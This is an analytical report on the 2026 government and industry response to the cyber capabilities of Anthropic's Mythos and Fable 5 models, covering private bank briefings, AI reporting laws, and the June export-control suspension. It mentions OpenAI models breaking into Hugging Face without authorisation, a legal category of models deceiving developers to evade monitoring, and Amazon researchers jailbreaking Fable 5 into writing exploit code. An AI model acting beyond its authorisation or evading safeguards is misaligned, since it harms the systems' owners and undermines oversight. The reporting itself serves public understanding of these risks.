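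The chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended the meeting, while Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). JPMorgan was the only bank among the launch partners that Anthropic listed in *Project Glasswing* (2026), so it already had the model. The other banks could install updates faster and disconnect vulnerable systems, but they could not use the model to search their own software unless they were among the 40 or so further organisations that Anthropic did not name.

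According to Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026), every bank at the meeting was "systemically important", meaning that the wider financial system depends on its survival. Smaller banks, which usually have fewer security staff, were not invited.

Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives on 10 April to discuss cybersecurity, and Mythos was one of the topics. Authorities in India, Japan and Australia held similar meetings. White reports in *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* that the European Commission was in contact with Anthropic about how it would prevent misuse.

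Banks are probably the easiest industry to warn in private, because there are few large ones and their regulators already know whom to call. Water companies are much harder to bring together. Platformer pointed out that news of Iranian hackers breaking into US water and energy utilities appeared on the same day as the Glasswing announcement. Yet none of these reports of the April meetings mentions utilities.

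### The Five Eyes statement of June

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned company boards on 22 June in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The heads of six agencies signed it, including the heads of CISA, the NSA's cybersecurity directorate and Britain's NCSC. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months.

The agencies asked executives to do five things:

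- disconnect systems that do not need to be online
- install security updates faster
- deal with old software that its maker no longer supports
- restrict and regularly review who can reach critical systems
- rehearse for a break-in on the assumption that one will happen.

They also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, for example to find vulnerabilities earlier and notice unusual activity.

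The signatories named no model or company and presented no evidence. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that they did not cite classified sources either, and that their advice has hardly changed in decades. The agencies admitted that the advice was old, but reasonably argued that if AI mainly helps attackers find familiar kinds of flaw sooner, the familiar repairs become more urgent. The lack of evidence is a bigger weakness, because executives who doubted the forecast had no way to check it. The NSA had been using Mythos since at least April, so the signatories probably knew more than they published.

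CyberScoop also read the statement as a forecast that hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 would become broadly available to the public within the year. The agencies said that frontier models would transform cyber capabilities within months, which could happen even if the strongest models stayed restricted, but they did not predict broad public access.

The statement appeared ten days after the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, thought China was months or even weeks from matching American models. He concluded from the statement that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure should be able to use advanced US models to find vulnerabilities first, a position that fits awkwardly with the export controls.

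### The industry's "limited window"

Developers made their own public appeal on 27 August in an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). TechInformed reports that by early September the letter had over 150 signatories, including major banks and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into in July.

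The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months", and said that defenders had limited time to prepare. Their requests were more detailed than those of the Five Eyes agencies. They asked every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as an emergency and to let only critical business operations interrupt the repairs. They suggested using cheap models to check large amounts of software and frontier models for the hardest problems. They also recommended that operators add and test other protections around any system they cannot update without disrupting an essential service.

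They asked security companies to test defences continuously against frontier models and to help essential services install the tools. They asked governments to pay for defence where hospitals, water utilities and local authorities cannot, to speed up programmes that give vetted defenders access to strong models, and to impose consequences on attackers. Their requests to AI developers included responsible access to models, "significant funding", training and practical help.

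The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that none of the signatories promised a specific sum of money. They also didn't propose that developers release models more slowly, although that would have lengthened the window too. Many of them sell the tools they recommended, which may explain why the letter is much more specific about using AI than about holding it back. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and the banks that signed buy such tools.

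### The national warnings of November

By November, governments could describe attacks that had already happened. At the start of the month, the NCSC warned in its annual review that British infrastructure would probably suffer repeated AI-powered attacks over the next two years, most likely from hostile states such as Russia and China. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents. He attributed this to AI letting attackers find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years, rather than to new methods of attack.

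Horne asked organisations to spend more on security and to treat Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic protections, as a starting point. The government had provided some funding itself, including £70 million for a centre to identify vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the economy.

The review's statistics give little information about AI-assisted attacks because they cover the year to 31 August, and the NCSC dates the rise in such attacks from September. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It announced the rise in AI-assisted attacks in a separate notice in late November, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.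 Attackers were using cheap open models, as well as models to which illegal resellers had sold them access. The NCSC asked organisations to prepare for the volume and duration of these attacks, since a security team that can handle one intruder may not cope with a program that attacks continuously.

Italy and Switzerland warned in the last full week of November about autonomous AI-driven attacks on organisations in their critical infrastructure sectors, according to Help Net Security. On 30 November, Canada's Office of the Chief Information Officer warned the public that government websites might go offline while staff installed security patches. Global Affairs Canada had discovered the breach of its export permit system on 25 November and restored the service on 28 November, but the foreign minister did not direct officials to contact the affected users until 30 November. By then, users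 could still watch for fraud, but it was too late to keep their documents out of the system.

### Whether to warn in private

The case for private warning is strongest for individual flaws. If Anthropic had announced in March exactly where Mythos had found a flaw in an operating system, attackers could have started on an exploit before the maintainers finished the repair. Security researchers therefore usually tell the maintainers first. Anthropic did this with a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic published the details after the maintainers had patched the flaw.

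For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, so the hash does not help attackers. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written that exact text by April. This lets a developer prove later that it was not inventing its discoveries. Until the details appear, outsiders still have to trust the developer about how serious the flaws are.

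None of this requires secrecy about the model itself. Telling the public that an unreleased model is good at hacking doesn't reveal a flaw for attackers to exploit. There are other reasons to keep quiet about a model. Platformer raises the concern that publicity makes its weights a more attractive target for thieves, and officials may want time to prepare advice to include in the first public warning. These reasons can justify a few weeks' silence, but they weaken quickly once dozens of companies are using the model.

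Maintainers also have to use the time to fix flaws. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in April that open-weight models would take about six months to match the leading ones at finding bugs. By September, near the end of that period, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws that Mythos users had discovered. They may have fixed the worst ones first, in which case the percentage understates the benefit.

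Critics of private warnings object that officials depend on the developer's account. In March, an official who heard that Mythos made large attacks much more likely had no published test to check the claim against. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the most striking thing was how far everyone relied on a few private companies that do not answer to the public. Giving government testers access is a good remedy. The NSA and CAISI apparently got access within weeks, and UK AISI published its own results in April, but CISA still had to rely on what others told it.

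Uneven access is harder to remedy. Some security experts and open-source developers argued that Anthropic should release Mythos to all defenders, not only its chosen partners, but Anthropic could not have done that without also giving it to attackers. Vetting users is a compromise. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models with fewer blocked requests. Excluded defenders can also use smaller models, which Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thinks may achieve comparable results in skilled hands. But a small hospital may have no security professionals to apply for access or to get such results from smaller models.

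Some officials who receive private warnings also have an interest in exploiting the flaws. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and intelligence agencies are known to stockpile exploits. Morgan Adamski, formerly executive director of US Cyber Command, expects a debate over which flaws the government may keep for its own operations, because the same flaws can exist in American systems. Stockpiled exploits can also reach other attackers. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to be the NSA's, and attackers later used some of them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history. Reporting flaws directly to software maintainers reduces this risk, because a flaw is much less useful to spies once it has been fixed.

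Private warnings also leak. The Treasury's meeting with the banks stayed out of the news for only two days. When warnings leak, markets react to incomplete information. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks fell by about 5–6% at the opening of trading after the draft announcement of Mythos became public, according to Longport's *AI's Next Shock*. Opening prices can reverse within hours, so this doesn't show lasting damage. A bigger problem is that some companies knew more than others. Many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April, so some probably had it before the leak, and several launch partners are publicly traded. A planned announcement would also have moved share prices, but it would have given every investor the same information at once.

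The last complaint is that the warning advertises the product, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how capable it is. Anthropic published the model's future price on the same page as its warning. But the company's motive doesn't settle whether the warning was true, and by the end of April the warning had support from people with no reason to promote Anthropic, including UK AISI's testers and the Mozilla engineers who confirmed flaws in their own browser. A commercial motive is a good reason to demand outside tests early, but it doesn't justify ignoring a warning that has passed them.

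### What developers must report by law

Anthropic briefed federal officials voluntarily. California and the EU already have laws that require developers to report certain dangers, and New York's will take effect in 2027, but all three mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

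- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and death or injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

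A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs a model step by step therefore seems to fall outside this part of the definition, although the Mythos warnings were mainly about that kind of misuse.

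The break-in at Hugging Face shows how high the threshold is. OpenAI's models acted without authorisation, but nobody is known to have been physically hurt, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. SB 53 would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the models had deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes.

Another part of SB 53 comes closer to covering Mythos. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the same office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This applies even to models that nobody outside the company has used. But the summaries cover risks from the developer's own use, while Anthropic was warning mainly about what attackers would do with models like Mythos. SB 53 also requires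 a public report on each new model, but the report isn't due until the developer deploys the model, which is too late for an early warning.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows the Californian law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

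The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, gives signatories two days to submit a first report on disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

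The Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the test for "systemic risk", so this duty can apply before release. The law presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission would learn from this notice that a model bound for the EU market exists, but not that it is good at hacking.

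| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Would it have covered the March warning about Mythos? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident report | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, because no incident had happened |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months by default | Only the risks of Anthropic's own use |
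| RAISE Act, incident report | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No, for the same reason, and it was not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, incident report | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No, because no incident had happened |
| EU AI Act, notification | A model meets or will meet the systemic-risk test | Two weeks | Only the model's existence, if Anthropic meant it for the EU market |

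Employees can also warn officials. SB 53 protects those who assess or manage these risks if they tell the authorities that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They can do this before a model is released or any incident occurs, which would give officials a source other than the company's briefing.

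## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The information that led to the June suspension reached the US government in a phone call from Amazon, not through any of these reporting laws. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release. Nolan reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the government applied export controls a day after the call, the first time it had used them to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

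Officials and Anthropic disagree about much of what happened. The on-the-record evidence is Anthropic's published statements, two letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reporters obtained, and a post on X by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar. Most of the rest comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to the company, and each group had an interest in blaming the other.

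### Testing and approval before 9 June

US agencies had access to Mythos for several weeks before its release and were experimenting with it, according to a Financial Times story in The Irish Times, and several officials had raised concerns about the danger to critical infrastructure such as the financial system. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. It doesn't give the government's share of those hours.

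Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also claims the government explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. No official has publicly confirmed an approval, and the executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing, gave the government no power to block a release. But several sources told Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

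The claim that officials tried to prevent the models' release is probably a misreading. On 12 June, an unnamed official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to "pause releasing" the models, according to Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reported this as an attempt to prevent the release. Axios's fuller story the next day dates the attempt to Friday 12 June, when the model had been public for three days and officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw it. Sacks and Anthropic's own sources also describe a demand made that Friday.

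Some officials had wanted export controls earlier, for a different reason. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to get access to Mythos. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

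The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over another company's access. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off that access without any such threat. Other news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

### How Amazon's finding reached the White House

While testing Fable 5 in the week of its release, Amazon's researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan.

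According to two sources familiar with Amazon, the government learned of the finding almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call scheduled with White House officials on Thursday 11 June about something else. He mentioned the finding, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

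In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for feedback in general terms and Jassy used an unrelated call to give it. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

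Jassy had little financial reason to want a shutdown. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Herrera and Nolan could not find out whether he expected his comments to lead to export controls.

At least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. The officials who spoke to Fox Business claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Nobody has publicly named the five. On 12 June, Anthropic believed that the government had received one potential jailbreak, which was narrow and exposed only minor flaws.

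The White House asked the NSA to check the finding. Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency believed it was possible to strip away Fable 5's guardrails, and a White House official told Politico that the administration felt it had "proof". The NSA has not published its review. The agency may have found that an attacker could remove the safeguards altogether, or only confirmed that Amazon's technique worked, which Anthropic did not deny.

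### The calls of 12 June

Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Dario Amodei. He joined three calls that day with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick.

According to Politico's government sources, the officials urged Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and work with them on the vulnerabilities. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and much less dangerous than a universal one. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled that he would not switch off a model with a known security flaw.

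Their complaint has some merit. In April, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. An official who hears that someone has bypassed them has good reason to ask for a pause while experts work out the extent of the bypass. One person familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

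| Disputed point | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Amodei was available | Anthropic said he was at a wellness retreat (unnamed officials) | "Absolutely false" (company spokesperson); he was on the phone within 75 minutes (unnamed source) |
| What officials demanded | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Sacks, on the record) | Take the models down within 90 minutes (unnamed source) |
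| What evidence they gave | They notified Anthropic of the jailbreak (Sacks) | No details in the first call (unnamed source); only verbal evidence by that night (company statement) |
| Whether Anthropic refused | Amodei refused (Sacks) | It never refused to fix anything (unnamed source) |
| Whether the order was a last resort | It followed hours of "begging" (unnamed White House official) | There was no begging, only a deadline (unnamed source) |

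The timing partly supports the officials' account. An Anthropic source told Axios that the first call came at 1 p.m. Eastern time, so the 90-minute deadline expired at 2:30 p.m., but Lutnick's letter did not arrive until 5:21 p.m. The government let the deadline pass and kept talking for up to three hours. The two sides may be describing the same answer differently. Anthropic's sources deny that it refused to fix the flaw, but none of them claims that Amodei agreed to take the model down first. Sacks's account may be second-hand, because Politico does not list him among the people on the calls.

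Trump personally authorised the restriction and put Lutnick in charge of the matter, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Quartz (2026).

### What Lutnick's letter ordered

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence from the Commerce Department before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever they were, and expressly included deemed exports. The requirement took effect immediately, would last "until further notice", and carried the threat of criminal and civil penalties. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story, quotes the main passage. Read literally, the requirement also covered Americans abroad, although Anthropic and most news reports mentioned only foreign nationals.

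Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter but described its reasons differently. Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to the Reuters account in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions and only cited laws about technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The most likely explanation is that the letter named a danger the law recognises but gave no facts to show it was real. Anthropic complained that evening that the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern.

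Officials had spent the afternoon discussing a jailbreak of one model, but the letter was about who might obtain two models. The law Lutnick relied on may explain some of the difference. He used a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an expert who said this was the first time the power had been used. Export lawyers doubt that the power covers models that people only use remotely.

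Unnamed sources gave the press two further reasons. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

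Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* connects this suspicion with the South Korean company. If that is right, Anthropic had granted the "access" and already withdrawn it. The connection is plausible, and it would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 when Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards. The selected partners who had Mythos 5 didn't need a jailbreak to use its cyber abilities.

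### Why everyone lost access

By about 10 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer because it could not reliably check users' nationality. A user's internet address shows roughly where their computer is, so Anthropic could have blocked most foreign countries, but a French student in Boston would still have had access. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one customer may have thousands of employees or may have built an app that lets strangers use the model. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, too many for it to realistically block only foreign nationals that evening.

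The case for switching off Mythos 5 everywhere is weaker. Only a few partners had it, and Anthropic knew who they were and could have asked each of them to restrict it to US citizens in the United States. Albergotti writes that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But Anthropic and other large American companies employ many foreign nationals, and a mistake could have led to criminal charges. When the government restored Mythos 5 two weeks later, it exempted the foreign employees of both Anthropic and its partners, which suggests that having to exclude them had been a real obstacle to keeping the model available.

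### Two weeks of negotiation

Talks resumed the next day. Lutnick and Cairncross spoke for the government. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, spoke for the company. Anthropic also sent three senior technical staff to Washington: Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher; Logan Graham, who leads its risk evaluations; and Dave Orr, its head of safeguards.

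On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. They argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

The first in-person meetings took place on Monday 15 June. A senior White House official warned that a resolution would probably take longer than a few days, according to Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think current methods cannot provide.

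Officials' distrust of Anthropic was another obstacle. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had damaged its relationship with the government. Officials also resented that Anthropic had publicly dismissed Amazon's report and enlisted an outside expert whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough if perfect safeguards were impossible.

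Amodei and Trump both attended a G7 roundtable in Évian, France, on 17 June, where Amodei urged leaders not to "splinter" over AI regulation. The next day, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and develop a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

### How the models came back

Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had found. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards.

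Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Reddie describes the organisations as major US firms and government agencies. The government could approve these users by name, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so Fable 5's return depended much more on its safeguards.

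The department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic switched the models off, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July through Anthropic's services, and soon afterwards through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to them and to more US organisations, so officials kept some influence over who could use the model after the formal controls ended.

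### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced four commitments to the government along with the return of Fable 5:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give selected agencies earlier and wider access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with its own staff to help them test.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It will also share its threat reports before publication and join the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
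- It will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry.

The published evidence doesn't settle whether these commitments were conditions for lifting the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. CyberScoop describes an agreement to deploy the models with new guardrails. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June also cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments. Anthropic describes the four commitments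 as a mix of new proposals and work begun before the dispute, and does not call them conditions.

The new classifier was probably a condition in practice for lifting the suspension, because officials had asked for a repair from the first day. It is less clear whether the four commitments were also conditions. They probably helped persuade the department, but Anthropic's announcement gives no deadlines, amounts or penalties for breaking them, so the government's main leverage is that Lutnick could send another letter.

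### The Pentagon lawsuit

Throughout the dispute, Anthropic was suing the government over the Defense Department's 3 March decision to designate the company a supply chain risk. Sacks wrote that people who linked the export controls to the earlier quarrel with the Pentagon were wrong, and a White House official told Axios that the two were completely unrelated. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

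No public evidence shows that officials used the order to gain an advantage in the lawsuit, and none of the reported terms for lifting the suspension concerned the lawsuit. Relations had also improved in the spring, when both sides described the meetings about Mythos as productive.

The earlier fight may still have made officials less willing to accept Amodei's word that the jailbreak was minor. One official told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance despite its reputation as a "bad actor", but now had doubts. "They screwed us," the official said. After the models returned, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

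### Customers, foreign staff and allied governments

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers probably depended on it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. When it returned, the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, and some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions. Others objected to the price, because Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 7 July, for up to half of a user's weekly allowance, and then charge for it separately. Anthropic later extended subscribers' access to 12 July.

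Investors worried about the precedent. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, and its $965 billion valuation depended on selling its best models around the world. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank thought anything more than a temporary interruption would be "not great news for U.S. tech firms", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own models. Many of the company's staff were born abroad and needed the models for their work. The foreign employees had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, until Lutnick's second letter exempted them.

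The order made no exception for allies. By its terms, even UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, would have needed a licence to use the model again. *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) reports that the order stopped South Korean agencies and companies from using Mythos 5 just after they had joined Project Glasswing. South Korea's science ministry said on 14 June that it was still establishing the facts and discussing how to respond.

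European politicians used the shutdown to argue for AI that their own countries control. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call". The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Replacing American models would take years and a lot of money, so these statements are better evidence of lost trust than of a coming change in which models Europeans use.

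That loss of trust worked against the administration's own programme to promote exports of American AI. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Ball said the government's willingness to cut off foreign access to the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to its decision makers.

The government has not published a full account of the episode. The Commerce Department declined to comment on the first letter in June, and no official inquiry into the order is publicly known. The most serious claims about the episode, that six companies got past Fable 5's safeguards and that the NSA confirmed the danger, still depend on unnamed sources.

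## Export control law as a basis for suspending a model

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control law to stop Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners. That law mostly concerns goods, software and technical knowledge moving from one country to another. Customers used Fable 5 without receiving its weights, so lawyers disagree about whether providing access to it counted as an export.

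### Licences and letters to single companies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* extends these rules to nearly everything in the United States and to American products anywhere in the world.

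Most exports still don't need a licence. An exporter needs one only if another part of the regulations requires it because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or how they will use it. BIS keeps a public list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List. A company can usually export an unlisted item, such as an office chair, without a licence.

BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect without public consultation and normally stays confidential. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before announcing a broader public restriction. Nvidia received one in 2025,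 according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Lutnick used the same procedure against Anthropic, but his letter covered every foreign person.

### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick relied on one provision of the Act and one of the regulations.

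Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act concerns emerging technologies. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president leads a process in which several departments identify technologies essential to national security. They must consult the public and consider whether controls would work and how they would affect American research. The Commerce Secretary then controls exports of those technologies and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore approved of letters to single companies, but only for technologies identified through this process.

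On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). But he was comparing the order with an ordinary licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. He did not say whether anyone had identified the models as an emerging technology. If nobody had, this provision gives the order little support.

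The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, does not require any such process. Under *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The regulation defines a military-intelligence *use* narrowly, as work on listed military equipment, and a cyberattack on a bank would not obviously qualify. That definition hardly limits BIS, because it can also act when an item might reach a military-intelligence *user*, whatever the purpose.

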